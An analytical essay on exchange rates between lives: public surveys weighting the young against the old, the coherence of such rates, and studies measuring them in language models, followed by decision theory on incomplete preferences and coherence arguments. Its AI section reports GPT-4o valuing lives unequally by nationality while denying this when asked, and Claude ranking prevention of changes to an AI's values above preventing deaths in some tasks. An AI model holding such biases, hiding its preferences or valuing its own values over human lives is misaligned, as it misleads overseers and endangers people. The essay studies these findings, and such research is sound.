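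They used similar choices to compare 60-year-olds with younger people. The median respondent treated one 20-year-old as equal to eight 60-year-olds (the paper's abstract gives seven), one 30-year-old as equal to eleven, and one 40-year-old as equal to seven. A 20-year-old has less than three times as many years left as a 60-year-old, so the public favoured the young far more than counting life-years would justify. The rates rise and then fall with age, as the original DALY weights did. But even with those weights, and without discounting, a 20-year-old equals only about four 60-year-olds. Men and college graduates favoured the young more strongly than others did. Respondents' own age made no difference, so the preference does not look like self-interest.

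Johannesson and Johansson (1997), in *Is the valuation of a QALY gained independent of age?*, used choices of the same kind in Sweden and also found that people put more value on saving the young. Such surveys can compare dangers as well as victims. *Public Choices Between Life Saving Programs* (2000) estimates how many lives saved by treating drinking water people value as much as one life saved by screening for colon cancer, and compares this rate with what each programme costs per life saved. If the costs per life were in the same ratio as the public's weights, both programmes would cost the same per weighted life.

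Cropper and colleagues also measured rates between lives saved now and lives saved later. The median respondent treated one life today as equal to 2.3 lives in five years' time, but to only six lives in 25 years' time. If the five-year rate applied to every five-year period, the second figure would be 2.3⁵, or about 64. The two figures come from different groups of respondents, but someone who held both would reverse some of their choices as time passed. Their rate would grow by a factor of 2.3 over the first five years, but by an average factor of only about 1.3 over each later five-year period. Today, they would rather save two people in 25 years than one person in 20 years. After 20 years, they would want to save the one person instead, as the mining company switched to Carlos.

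Some of these answers may not measure what the researchers wanted to know. Of the people in the Washington area who always chose to save lives today, 31% explained that technological progress would provide a way to save the others. They were predicting that the future victims would survive, which the question had ruled out. The wording of the question also had a major effect on the rate in a telephone survey of about 1,700 people, reported in *Saving Lives in the Present versus Saving Lives in the Future* (Johannesson and Johansson, 1997). The survey asked some respondents how many future lives equalled 100 lives today, and others how many lives today equalled 100 future lives. A person with fixed weights would give the same rate either way.

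### Three comparisons in York

The age rates from the American surveys could not conflict, because each one compared a younger group with 60-year-olds. Dolan and Tsuchiya designed a study in which one person's rates could conflict. They wrote to 1,500 people on the electoral register in York, offered £15 for an interview, and interviewed 130 people who broadly matched the general population in age and sex. The respondents imagined five groups of patients, aged 5, 20, 35, 55 and 70, who would all die within days, and ranked them by who should get another five years of life. Because every patient would gain the same five years, a preference for the young could not come from a difference in years gained.

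Each respondent then made three person trade-offs between the groups they had ranked first, third and fifth. For instance, they said how many people in their first group a programme would have to treat to be as good as one that treated 100 people in their fifth group. In one version of the interview, respondents on average judged treating 100 people in the fifth group as good as treating 59 in the third, and treating 100 in the third as good as treating 52 in the first. By the product rule, 100 people in the fifth group should equal about 31 in the first, since 0.59 × 0.52 = 0.31, but the average answer was 43.

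A hospital that used all three averages as exchange rates could make a loop of trades like Robert's and save 31 people in the first group when it could have saved 43.

The interview had four versions. The starting number was either 100 or 1,000 people, and the comparison between the first and fifth groups came either before the other two comparisons or between them. In the table, the direct rate is the answer to that comparison, and the predicted rate is the product of the other two answers. The researchers calculated this product for each person before averaging.

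| Version | People | Direct rate | Predicted rate | People with direct rate above predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients, extreme groups first | 29 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 83% |
| 100 patients, extreme groups second | 31 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 52% |
| 1,000 patients, extreme groups first | 34 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 1,000 patients, extreme groups second | 36 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 81% |

Very few individuals came close to satisfying the product rule in any version. Many also violated ordinal transitivity, a weaker condition that requires the direct rate to be the most extreme of the three. Between 10% and 41% of respondents failed this test, depending on the version, and people over 65 failed it more than twice as often as people under 35. When Dolan and Tsuchiya excluded these respondents, the averages fitted the product rule much better. In the version where the two figures had been 0.43 and 0.33,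 both became 0.33. They concluded that the product rule holds on average among people who pass the weaker test, and recommended that later studies check for ordinal transitivity.

This conclusion is too generous, because the exclusions were bound to narrow the gap in the averages. Someone who breaks ordinal transitivity gives a direct rate at least as high as one of their other two rates. No rate was above one, so the product of those two, which is the predicted rate, can't be higher than either of them. Everyone the researchers excluded therefore had a direct rate equal to or above the predicted one, and most of the averages were wrong in that direction. The people who remained did not follow the product rule individually either. In three of the four versions, about three quarters of them still gave a direct rate above the predicted one, and larger misses in the other direction balanced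 the average.

### Why the direct rate is too moderate

Random error can't explain this pattern. Careless answers should fall above the product about as often as below it, but in three versions more than four fifths were above it. Respondents split almost evenly only in the version with 100 patients and the extreme groups second, so only that version looks like the product rule with noise added.

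Dolan and Tsuchiya explain this by proposing that people consider differences as well as ratios. To follow the product rule in the first version, the average respondent would have had to save 31 people instead of 100, or 69 fewer. Someone who finds that loss too large might stop at 43. If so, the gap between the direct and predicted rates should widen when the numbers are ten times as large, because the same ratio would then mean about 690 fewer survivors. The gap did widen. When the extreme groups came first, the direct rate was 30% above the predicted one with 100 patients and 48% above it with 1,000. When they came second, it went from 9% below to 50% above. Each version had only about 30 respondents, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

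Another possibility is that people don't vary their answers enough. Baron and Ubel (2002), in *Types of inconsistency in health-state utility judgments*, give the example of someone who answers "half" to every question. This person says that blindness is half as bad as being both blind and deaf, and that being both blind and deaf is half as bad as death. These answers imply that blindness is a quarter as bad as death, but the person says it is half as bad.

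Baron and Ubel asked 114 people online two kinds of question about disabilities and death. One was a person trade-off. The other asked how large one difference in health was compared with another, such as the difference between normal health and deafness compared with that between normal health and death. With both methods, the direct ratio averaged more than one and a half times the product it should have equalled. The second method involves no choice between patients, so worries about the number of survivors can't explain the error there. People's answers seem to drift towards the middle of whatever scale they are using.

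This habit probably affected the answers in York too, but it doesn't explain why the gap grew with the number of patients, since someone who always says "half" would say it for both 100 patients and 1,000. Both explanations may be partly right, but a person who cares about the size of the loss has a consistent view without a fixed exchange rate, while a person who avoids the ends of the scale has given at least one answer they don't mean.

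Dolan and Tsuchiya also point out that respondents may have changed their minds during the interview. Someone who began by putting 5-year-olds first might decide halfway through that 20-year-olds matter more. Their answers would then conflict even if their views were consistent at every moment. Repeating the ranking at the end would not resolve this, because it could not show when or how often they changed their minds.

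### Consistent people with inconsistent averages

A health service that wants to follow public opinion has to combine many people's exchange rates. The combined rates can break the product rule even when each person's own rates follow it. Suppose three people answer as follows.

| | 50-year-olds equal to one child | 70-year-olds equal to one 50-year-old | 70-year-olds equal to one child |
|---|---|---|---|
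| Ann | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Carol | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Each of the three people has consistent exchange rates, but the medians of their rates are inconsistent. By the medians, a child equals one 50-year-old and a 50-year-old equals one 70-year-old, yet a child equals four 70-year-olds. A hospital that adopted all three medians could switch from saving four 70-year-olds to saving one child, then to saving one 50-year-old, then to saving one 70-year-old. It would lose three lives, although none of the three people would have made all of those switches.

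Ordinary averages have the same problem, which geometric means avoid. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. In the example, the geometric means are about 1.6, 1.6 and 2.5, and the product of the first two equals the third. The method of combining answers can also change which age gets the greatest weight. In surveys about life extensions, the same responses can favour 10-year-olds under one method and 30-year-olds under another.

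### Showing people their inconsistencies

Dolan and Tsuchiya report that violations fell in an earlier study when Baron and colleagues pointed out such conflicts to respondents. Baron and Ubel recommend building these checks into surveys, so that people can bring their answers closer to their true values or work out for the first time what those values are.

Their strongest example is the belief that saving a life is equally valuable whatever the patient's health afterwards. In the online test, people judged two differences in health to be exactly equal about twice as often when both differences started from death as in other comparisons. Suppose treatment A saves people's lives but leaves them blind, treatment B cures blindness, and treatment C saves people's lives with their sight intact. Someone judges that giving A to 10 people is as good as giving C to 10 people, and that giving B to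 10 people is half as good as either.

If C for one person counts as 1, giving A and then B to 10 people is worth 10 + 5 = 15, while giving C to 14 people is worth 14. The respondent would therefore choose A and B, saving 10 people with full sight when they could have saved 14. Some researchers have defended such answers as statements about fairness between patients, which need not add up like measures of health. Baron and Ubel reply that anyone who didn't know which group they would be in would prefer C, because it gives everyone a better chance. A supporter of equal value could refuse to add A and B together, since they go to the same patients, but then the survey answers can't be used as weights in a total.

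Most people shown this example would probably change something, but consistency alone doesn't tell them what. A respondent whose answers matched the York averages of 59, 52 and 43 could lower 43 to 31, so that one person in the first group counts as more than three in the fifth. Or they could keep 43 and raise 52 to 73, so that one person in the first group counts as 2.3 in the fifth. Both sets of rates are consistent, but two hospitals using different sets would sometimes save different patients. An interviewer who always asks people to reconsider their last answer will unintentionally influence the weights those people end up with.

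### Exchange rates in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured exchange rates in language models. They described two states of the world, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders because the order can change the answer. They tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property.

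The replies aren't perfectly regular, so the researchers assumed that each outcome has a utility that varies randomly around an average. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. It gives 50% when the gap is zero and approaches 100% as the gap grows. The researchers looked for the averages and variances that best matched the model's replies.

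To compare lives, they used outcomes that involved different numbers of people from different countries, and fitted a curve for each country X:

U(N lives in X) = a × ln N + b,

where a measures how strongly the utility responds to the number of lives, and b how high the whole curve lies. Each country has its own a and b. The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves have the same height. For GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, Mazeika and colleagues reported that roughly 10 American lives equalled one Japanese life. Chinese lives ranked above American ones, and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. They add that the same model may deny any such preference if someone asks about it directly.

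Even a weak bias can produce an exchange rate of ten to one. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). Suppose the gap between b₁ and b₂ is 0.5 in two models. If a is 0.5 in the first model, its rate is e¹, or about 2.7. If a is 0.2 in the second, its rate is e^2.5, or about 12. Both models favour the first country equally strongly when the numbers of lives are equal, but the second model's choices depend less on the numbers, so it takes many more lives to outweigh the same bias. The second model would usually choose one life from the favoured country over ten from the other, but this may be due as much to its low sensitivity to numbers as to any preference between nationalities.

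The logarithm also means that these rates are not fixed weights like Robert's. On such a curve, saving 100 people instead of 10 adds as much utility as saving 1,000 instead of 100, although the first change saves 90 more people and the second saves 900 more. The curve may not reflect how the model values lives. The utilities come from how often the model makes each choice, so a model that simply picked the larger number more reliably when the ratio between the two numbers was larger could produce the same curve.

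The fitted rates also can't be used to test whether the model obeys the product rule, because the fitting gives each outcome a single average utility. If some number of American lives has the same utility as some number of Chinese lives, and that has the same utility as some number of Pakistani lives, then the American and Pakistani numbers must have equal utility too. The evidence for coherence comes from other tests. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices more accurately in larger models. When they picked three outcomes at random, the chance that the largest models' preferences formed a cycle was below 1%. They concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

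### The same choice in a different task

Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions without giving the models a task, but people usually use language models to write or plan something. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the task changes the choice. Five models were told that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or were given no task. Each model could reason for up to several hundred words before choosing between two options. The study collected more than 1.2 million choices. About half compared outcomes from a set of 50, which included preventing one death in each of seven world regions.

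The overall ranking of the 50 outcomes hardly changed from task to task, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. But about 61% of outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two tasks. Among outcomes about human life, the correlation between the two tasks that differed most was 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 0.42 for Qwen3-30B. Claude was less consistent about preventing changes to an AI's own values, which it ranked above preventing a death in six of the seven regions when the task was a school essay, in two when it was a video script, and in none for the other tasks.

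Trhlik and colleagues measured changes in exchange rates by dividing the utility of one outcome by the utility of another, with "no change" fixed at zero. They then divided the largest of the five results by the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, this ratio averaged 2.47 across the five models. A change that large in the relative weights of two groups of patients would be serious. The two hospitals' weights differed by almost the same factor, 2.5, because one counted a child as five 70-year-olds and the other as two. Together, they let one person die whom they could have saved.

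The 2.47 figure doesn't quite measure such a change, for three reasons. First, it covers all pairs of the 50 outcomes, including money, animals and nuclear war, rather than only pairs of human lives. The median change between a human life and a sum of money was smaller, at 1.89 times. Second, a ratio of utilities equals an exchange rate only if each extra life adds the same utility. Mazeika and colleagues instead fitted logarithmic curves, and the number of American lives equal to one Japanese life depends on the gap between those curves, so the tenfold rate and the 2.47 are different kinds of number. Third, the largest of five estimates will exceed the smallest even if they differ only by chance. When the researchers compared the tasks two at a time, the typical change was 1.55 times.

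There is still good evidence that the task matters. In a separate part of the study, the models compared countries on qualities such as culture and democracy. For one model, changing the task significantly altered the answers in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Rewording the question did so in only 10% of comparisons, and changing the randomness of the model's replies did so in 5%. Earlier checks had mostly varied details like wording, so they could make preferences look steadier than they are in use. Trhlik and colleagues also cite a 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic, which found that one of its models' preferences shifted with who was asking and how, though in a narrower setting.

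They leave open whether a new task changes what a model prefers or only its guess about what the user wants to read. A student may defend one view in a school essay and another on Reddit without any change in values. The distinction matters less when the choice has consequences. If a charity used a model to divide its budget, and the division depended on whether the instructions mentioned a news article or a school essay, the charity could save fewer lives in either case.

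### Small improvements on a ladder

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a different test. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from the least to the most desirable, by changing one feature such as the severity of a recession. They compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers a mild recession to some other event should also prefer an even milder recession to that event, so it should choose each version at least as often as the less desirable ones. They counted how often this held across all seven versions.

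| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Time to reason helped all three GPT-5.4 models but made GLM-4.5 worse. Larger models weren't reliably better, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. When the models compared two versions of the same statement, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average. They failed when they had to compare each version with something else. This violates transitivity, because the model prefers the less severe recession to the more severe one, and the more severe one to the other event, but the other event to the less severe recession.

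The percentages can be misleading in two ways. A model fails on a whole set of seven versions if its choices shift by one in twenty in the wrong direction, so small irregularities count as much as large reversals. A model also passes if it makes the same choice for all seven versions, even if it should have responded to the improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the study, but with reasoning it showed a clear upward trend in only 58% of cases, the lowest share of any model. Some of its success may therefore come from not reacting to the changes.

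The study doesn't measure exchange rates between lives. The researchers left out statements that differed only in quantity, so no ladder compares saving ten people with saving twenty. The models did best in the "life and species" category, where those with reasoning passed 89% of the time, but that category had only four ladders.

These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. Three outcomes picked at random usually differ greatly in value, so even an irregular ranking will usually put them in the right order. The ladders test small steps, where a slight shift can reverse a choice. Trhlik and colleagues also found a stable broad ranking with unstable details. In York, too, most people kept their three rates in the right order but got the proportions wrong. An exchange rate depends on those proportions, so a stable ranking of very different outcomes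 is poor evidence of a stable rate between two groups of patients.

### What an unsteady answer shows

A person may also have no definite rate to report. Suppose a respondent thinks a child is worth more than two 70-year-olds and less than six, but has no view about the numbers in between. A person trade-off question requires one number, so they might say three on Monday and five on Tuesday. The answers would differ because their ranking is incomplete, like that of the doctor torn between two children and nine pensioners, though the difference would look like noise or a change of mind. If a hospital used both answers, its priorities would be inconsistent even though the respondent's views were not, because the survey forced them to be more precise than their views allowed.

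Researchers could test for this by asking for the highest and lowest acceptable rates instead of a single one. If some set of rates within a person's ranges obeys the product rule, their answers don't show incoherent values. The ladders offer a similar test for models. An agent with no view about two outcomes should still choose each about half the time after a small improvement to one. Ajayi and colleagues report that the models' choice probabilities were usually near zero or one instead. However, they had set the randomness in the models' replies to zero, which makes a model tend to repeat its most likely answer, so a slight leaning could look like a firm preference.

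Averaging repeated answers to a question helps separate noise from the other explanations, because it shrinks random errors. It would not shrink the excess in Baron and Ubel's ratios, since most of those errors go in the same direction. Changing the method then shows whether the question caused the error. The effect of wording that Johannesson and Johansson found suggests a flaw in the survey more than in its respondents, because few people would defend a rate that depends on which group the interviewer mentions first. But the survey is no longer the problem if someone has seen the conflict, has had time to think, and still insists on using all three rates to choose patients.

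## What coherence can and cannot show about good values

Someone whose exchange rates are all consistent with each other still has to decide what those rates should be. Suppose three administrators each have a fund that can save two children or eight old people. Ruth counts one child as five old people, Omar counts one old person as five children, and Lena counts only children.

| | Value of two children | Value of eight old people | Who gets the fund |
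|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (5 to 1) | 10 | 8 | Children |
| Omar (1 to 5) | 2 | 40 | Old people |
| Lena (1 to 0) | 2 | 0 | Children |

All three have complete and transitive rankings, and no series of trades could leave any of them worse off by their own weights. Anyone who rejects Omar's or Lena's weights therefore needs a reason other than incoherence.

Each of them then gets another $10,000, which could save three old people but can't help any child. Ruth and Omar spend it, while Lena leaves it in the bank and three people die. Her choice isn't dominated, because she doesn't care about old people. A critic who calls her unspent money a waste has therefore already judged that old people count for something.

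The Pareto principle would justify that judgement, since spending the money is better for three people and worse for no one. But it is a weak requirement. If Lena gave each old person a weight of one millionth, she would satisfy the principle by spending the $10,000 but still save one child over 900,000 old people.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi tried to get further from premises about coherence. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he considered someone who judges policies on behalf of a whole society. In its usual modern form, his theorem has three premises:

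1. Each person's preferences between gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so we can represent them by an expected utility, uᵢ.
2. The judge's preferences between the same gambles also meet those conditions.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the judge. If someone prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, the judge prefers it too.

It follows that the judge ranks gambles by a weighted sum,

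W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

in which every weight is positive. Harsanyi himself assumed only the part about indifference, which yields the sum but allows zero or negative weights.

A case with two patients shows where the adding comes from. Ann and Ben each have a utility of 1 if they live and 0 if they die. One coin toss saves Ann on heads and Ben on tails. Another saves both on heads and neither on tails. Each patient has an even chance of living under either toss, so both are indifferent, and so is the judge. Since the judge values a toss at the average of its results,

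½W(Ann) + ½W(Ben) = ½W(both) + ½W(neither).

If we set W(neither) at zero, W(both) equals W(Ann) + W(Ben).

A judge could resist the argument by preferring the toss that always saves somebody, because it avoids the risk that both patients die. The Robert who valued a second and third child less than the first would have this preference. But neither patient has any reason to share it, since each has the same chance of surviving either way. The theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities, unlike the two doctors who disagreed about the flu epidemic.

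Joe Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 2* uses a similar step to defend a gamble that many people dislike. A rescuer can either save one person for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble is like drawing from an urn of 100 numbered balls, where drawing ball 1 saves all 1,000 people and drawing any other ball saves no one. Moving one person's rescue from ball 1 to ball 2 makes the gamble neither better nor worse, because the two balls are equally likely to be drawn. We can keep moving people until every ball saves ten, so the gamble is as good as saving ten people for certain, which is better than saving one. Carlsmith adds that if 1,000 people are drowning and the certain option would save one of them at random, each has a 0.1% chance of living under that option and a 1% chance under the gamble, so all of them would want the rescuer to gamble.

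Harsanyi's three premises do not determine how large the weights should be. Ruth and Omar satisfy all of them, and Lena violates only the last part of premise 3.

We also cannot just ask for equal weights, because "equal weights" has no meaning until we can compare one person's utility with another's. Multiplying someone's utility function by a positive number changes none of their choices. Suppose we measure the child's and the old person's utility from 0 for death to 1 for survival, and Ruth's weights are 5 and 1. If we instead measure the old person's utility from 0 to 0.2, Ruth's weights become 5 and 5, but she makes the same decisions.

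To rule out Ruth's weights, someone has to say how much a child and a 70-year-old each lose by dying. If they lose the same, as Harris argued, equal treatment leads to the lives-saved goal. If the loss is the years they would have lived, the child loses about four and a half times as much. Whichever measure we use, we also need anonymity to conclude that equal losses matter equally whoever suffers them. Harsanyi reached equal weights by imagining an observer with an equal chance of being anyone in society. That is a plausible picture of impartiality, but Omar can reject it and still be coherent.

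### Losing a life through indecision

Ruth, Omar and Lena have an opinion about every pair of plans, but Maya, a doctor, does not. She is like the survey respondent who thought a child was worth more than two 70-year-olds and less than six but had no view about the numbers in between. She can't choose between saving two children and saving ten pensioners, or between saving two children and saving nine pensioners, though she would rather save ten pensioners than nine.

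This could lead to an avoidable death. Suppose Maya has enough money to save ten pensioners. Someone offers her the chance to save two children instead, and she accepts because she has no preference between the two options. Someone then offers her the chance to save nine of the pensioners instead of the children, and she accepts for the same reason. One pensioner she could have saved now dies, and nobody benefits.

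Many writers on AI have claimed that theorems prove that anyone who can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to make dominated choices. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) examines the usual candidates and finds that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives expected utility from conditions on preferences and doesn't involve dominated choices. Dutch book arguments, in which a bettor accepts bets that guarantee a loss, constrain only beliefs. Wald's complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

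Thornley also proposes that Maya protect herself by never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she gives up the ten pensioners, she refuses the nine and saves the two children. This policy never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. If it forced her to take something she liked less than the nine pensioners, she would also like that option less than the original ten. Every option available after the first swap would then be worse than the ten, and she would have foreseen this and declined the swap.

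Completeness matters beyond Maya's case. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions by describing trades that would exploit people who violated them. As Thornley points out, all of these arguments except the one for completeness assume that preferences are complete. Gustafsson considers the arguments compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity, which roughly says that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another, he finds only something close to such an argument.

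### Gustafsson's four offers

Gustafsson agrees that Maya could avoid the loss above, since nothing forces her to accept both swaps. He therefore builds a longer series of offers. In hospital terms, Maya again starts with the money for ten pensioners and knows about all four choices in advance:

1. She can settle for nine pensioners or go on.
2. If she goes on, she can settle for eight pensioners or go on.
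3. If she goes on again, she can settle for three children or go on.
4. Her last choice is between two children and the original ten pensioners.

She works backwards from the last choice, where she might pick either option. At choice 3, going on could leave her with two children instead of three, and could not lead to anything she prefers to three children, so she would settle. Choice 2 is therefore between eight pensioners and three children, and she might pick either. So at choice 1, going on could leave her with eight pensioners, and could not lead to anything she prefers to nine pensioners. She settles for nine, although she could have saved ten by refusing every offer.

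Thornley's policy still works here. If Maya turns down nine pensioners, she won't later take eight, and if she turns down three children, she won't later take two. She can safely go on, and will end up with three children or ten pensioners.

Gustafsson rejects such policies. He holds that only the options still open should affect whether a choice is rational, so the nine pensioners are irrelevant once Maya can no longer save them. At choice 2, she doesn't prefer saving three children to saving eight pensioners, and he sees no reason why an offer she refused should determine which group she saves.

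Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule for choosing among whole plans. When an agent's preferences leave a tie, the agent avoids any plan worse than one that was available earlier. Petersen proves that people with gaps in their preferences can follow this rule without making dominated choices, even under uncertainty. The rule uses past options only to break ties, so Maya never has to take something she likes less than another currently available option.

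This is a good enough reason for Maya to use the rule. She wants to save more pensioners rather than fewer, she can see that she may save one fewer if she ignores her earlier choices, and she gives up nothing by following the rule. Gustafsson may be right that Maya has no separate reason at choice 2 to refuse the eight pensioners, but she can have a reason at the start to adopt a plan and no reason later to abandon it.

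Maya's plan never makes her act against a preference, but a plan that protects people with circular preferences must. In the earlier pizza example, someone who foresaw all three trades could refuse the first. Gustafsson's version removes that weakness. Suppose the person has the onion slice. They can pay a penny now to keep it and end the trading. If they refuse, they can settle for pineapple, and if they refuse that, they must choose between mushroom and onion. They would choose mushroom at the end, which they like less than pineapple, so they would settle for pineapple before that. Since they prefer onion to pineapple even at the cost of a penny, they pay at once. They could have kept the onion slice for nothing, but only by turning down mushroom at the end, when they prefer it to onion.

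### What the dispute changes for the hospital

Thornley's criticism does not undermine the proof of one price per life, because Robert's goal already gives him a complete ranking. He can compare any two plans by how many people they save, and he ranks them equally if they save the same number. The criticism does apply to the further claim that anyone who avoids waste must have an exact exchange rate between children and the old. Maya is a counterexample to that claim, because she avoids waste but has only a range of rates.

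An auditor might still find a single rate in her accounts. If she can divide her projects and her plan for the whole year is undominated, the supporting-line theorem guarantees that some fixed weights fit the plan. For example, she might spend all year as if a child were worth four pensioners. But she could equally have chosen a plan that fitted a rate of three, and she would not have objected to it.

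One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* similarly objected that the rule merely moves the decision to the beginning, after which the agent acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen's article compares the agent to a mule that can't choose between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone either way. An auditor would see an agent acting as if its preferences were complete, as the commenter says, but Petersen is right that this doesn't reveal a preference. We therefore can't infer Maya's view of a child's worth from one year's spending, however orderly it is.

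John Wentworth, who writes on the theory of agents, has defended the stronger claim. *Why Not Subagents*, which he wrote with David Lorell, argues that anyone who avoids dominated choices must maximise a utility function. Thornley replied that the argument considers only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, in which an agent accepts a trade only if it is not worse on any of several internal rankings. Suppose Maya lets either of two colleagues veto a swap. One counts a child as two pensioners, and the other counts a child as six. Maya has the money to save nine pensioners, and could swap this for saving three children, then swap again to save ten pensioners. The first colleague vetoes the first swap, so she never reaches the ten. But she misses the extra life because she considers only one swap at a time, and both colleagues would have accepted a plan to make both swaps.

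Wentworth has also said that critics pay too much attention to von Neumann and Morgenstern. On his account, the relevant theorems start from resources. We infer an agent's preferences from what it gives up to get one thing instead of another. If its choices fit no utility function, it has used up resources it could have kept. He adds that the agent needn't value the resource for its own sake, just as Robert doesn't value money for itself.

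This describes the hospital argument well. Every dollar can go to any project, so an auditor can see that Robert paid a million dollars to save one life and refused to save others at $100 each. But it doesn't close the gap Thornley identified, because Maya's method wastes no money either. Wentworth himself acknowledges that an idealised financial market wastes nothing, yet doesn't in general behave like a single maximiser. The auditor also can't tell whether money was wasted without knowing what it was meant to buy, so the appeal to resources doesn't help with Lena's case.

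### Choices that fit any behaviour

Another criticism is that coherence rules out no behaviour. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function if we describe outcomes in enough detail. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates his argument with a creature that lies twitching on the ground. If we give a utility of 1 to the exact history in which it makes those twitches and 0 to every other history, the creature maximises utility.

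Whether Robert's worst decisions are coherent also depends on what he values. If he gives each patient a separate weight, he can justify almost any purchase, but it is still incoherent to let someone die when he could have saved them without making anyone else worse off. If he values whole histories, even that can be coherent, because he can prefer the history in which $990,000 stays in the bank and three dialysis patients die.

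Limiting what Robert can value might help. Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) considers an agent that moves through a series of states and values only the state it is in at a fixed final time. Such an agent can't justify going in circles by saying that it valued the states along the way. But Robert could still prefer a final state with fewer survivors, so we would have to add the assumption that more survivors are better.

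Broome's *Weighing Goods* offers a more general limit: we should distinguish two outcomes only if the difference between them could justify preferring one. Someone might prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look circular, but the person may think that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and not when it is Rome. If cowardice is a good reason for a preference, staying at home counts as two different outcomes, and the preferences are not circular.

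Gustafsson adopts a similar principle, which treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires us to be indifferent between them. He argues that without it, someone who paid to keep what they already had could always say that having it after refusing an exchange was a different outcome, so no preferences would ever break a rule of rationality.

With such a principle, coherence arguments rule things out, but they now depend partly on a judgement about reasons. Broome's reply to Diamond about the kidney depended on the judgement that unfairness to the loser is a real difference between outcomes. Robert could try to defend changing weights by saying that children admitted on Tuesdays are a separate group. Most of us would answer that the day of admission is no reason to save one child rather than another. We would be right, but a set of weights that counts the day of admission can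 be as consistent as one that ignores it.

Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) reaches a related conclusion, that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims or values. For example, a guest might leave the last apple in a bowl but take one if there are two. Adding a second apple has changed her choice between the first apple and nothing, which seems to violate a standard consistency condition. Her choices make sense once we know that she thinks it rude to take the last apple. The same kind of explanation is needed and available for Voorhoeve's doctor, who saves fingers rather than arms until someone is also dying.

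Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant. An observer may be able to invent a utility function for the twitching creature, but the creature may have actual preferences that its twitching frustrates. She compares two parked cars that look identical from outside, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim.

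Writing about whether advanced AI will come to pursue goals, Grace concluded that conflicts of this kind push agents towards coherence but don't guarantee it. The pressure could come from the agent itself, its designers or competition. She expects agents under this pressure to end up close to where they began. For example, someone who wavers between trading ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. She also notes that the pressure can't be very strong, since humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

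Her reply fits Robert better than it fits the twitching creature. If he sincerely wants to save lives, he won't accept an auditor's suggestion that he secretly wanted money in the bank. But Grace concedes that someone who steadily values red balls more on Tuesdays faces no internal pressure to change; Lena faces none either.

### The coherent Caligula

If coherence leaves so much open, someone could be perfectly coherent and thoroughly evil. The philosopher Allan Gibbard described such a person in 1999, in a discussion of Christine Korsgaard's work. His ideally coherent Caligula, named after the cruel Roman emperor, wants people to suffer, and all his other attitudes fit with this aim. The hospital proof applies to him too, because if he wants to torture as many people as possible on a fixed budget, he must act as if every victim had the same price.

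The example is a problem for constructivists, who hold that facts about what we have reason to do depend on our own judgements. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* sets out the version defended by Sharon Street. On her view, a person's reasons are whatever follows from their own practical point of view. For example, someone who judges that she must get to Rome at once has a reason to take a plane if nothing else will get her there, even if she doesn't know it. When two judgements clash, the more deeply held one takes precedence, so a person with a nut allergy who wants a long life has reason to refuse a chili that contains nuts. But if Caligula judges that he has reason to torture people, and no deeper judgement of his conflicts with it, then on this view he does have that reason.

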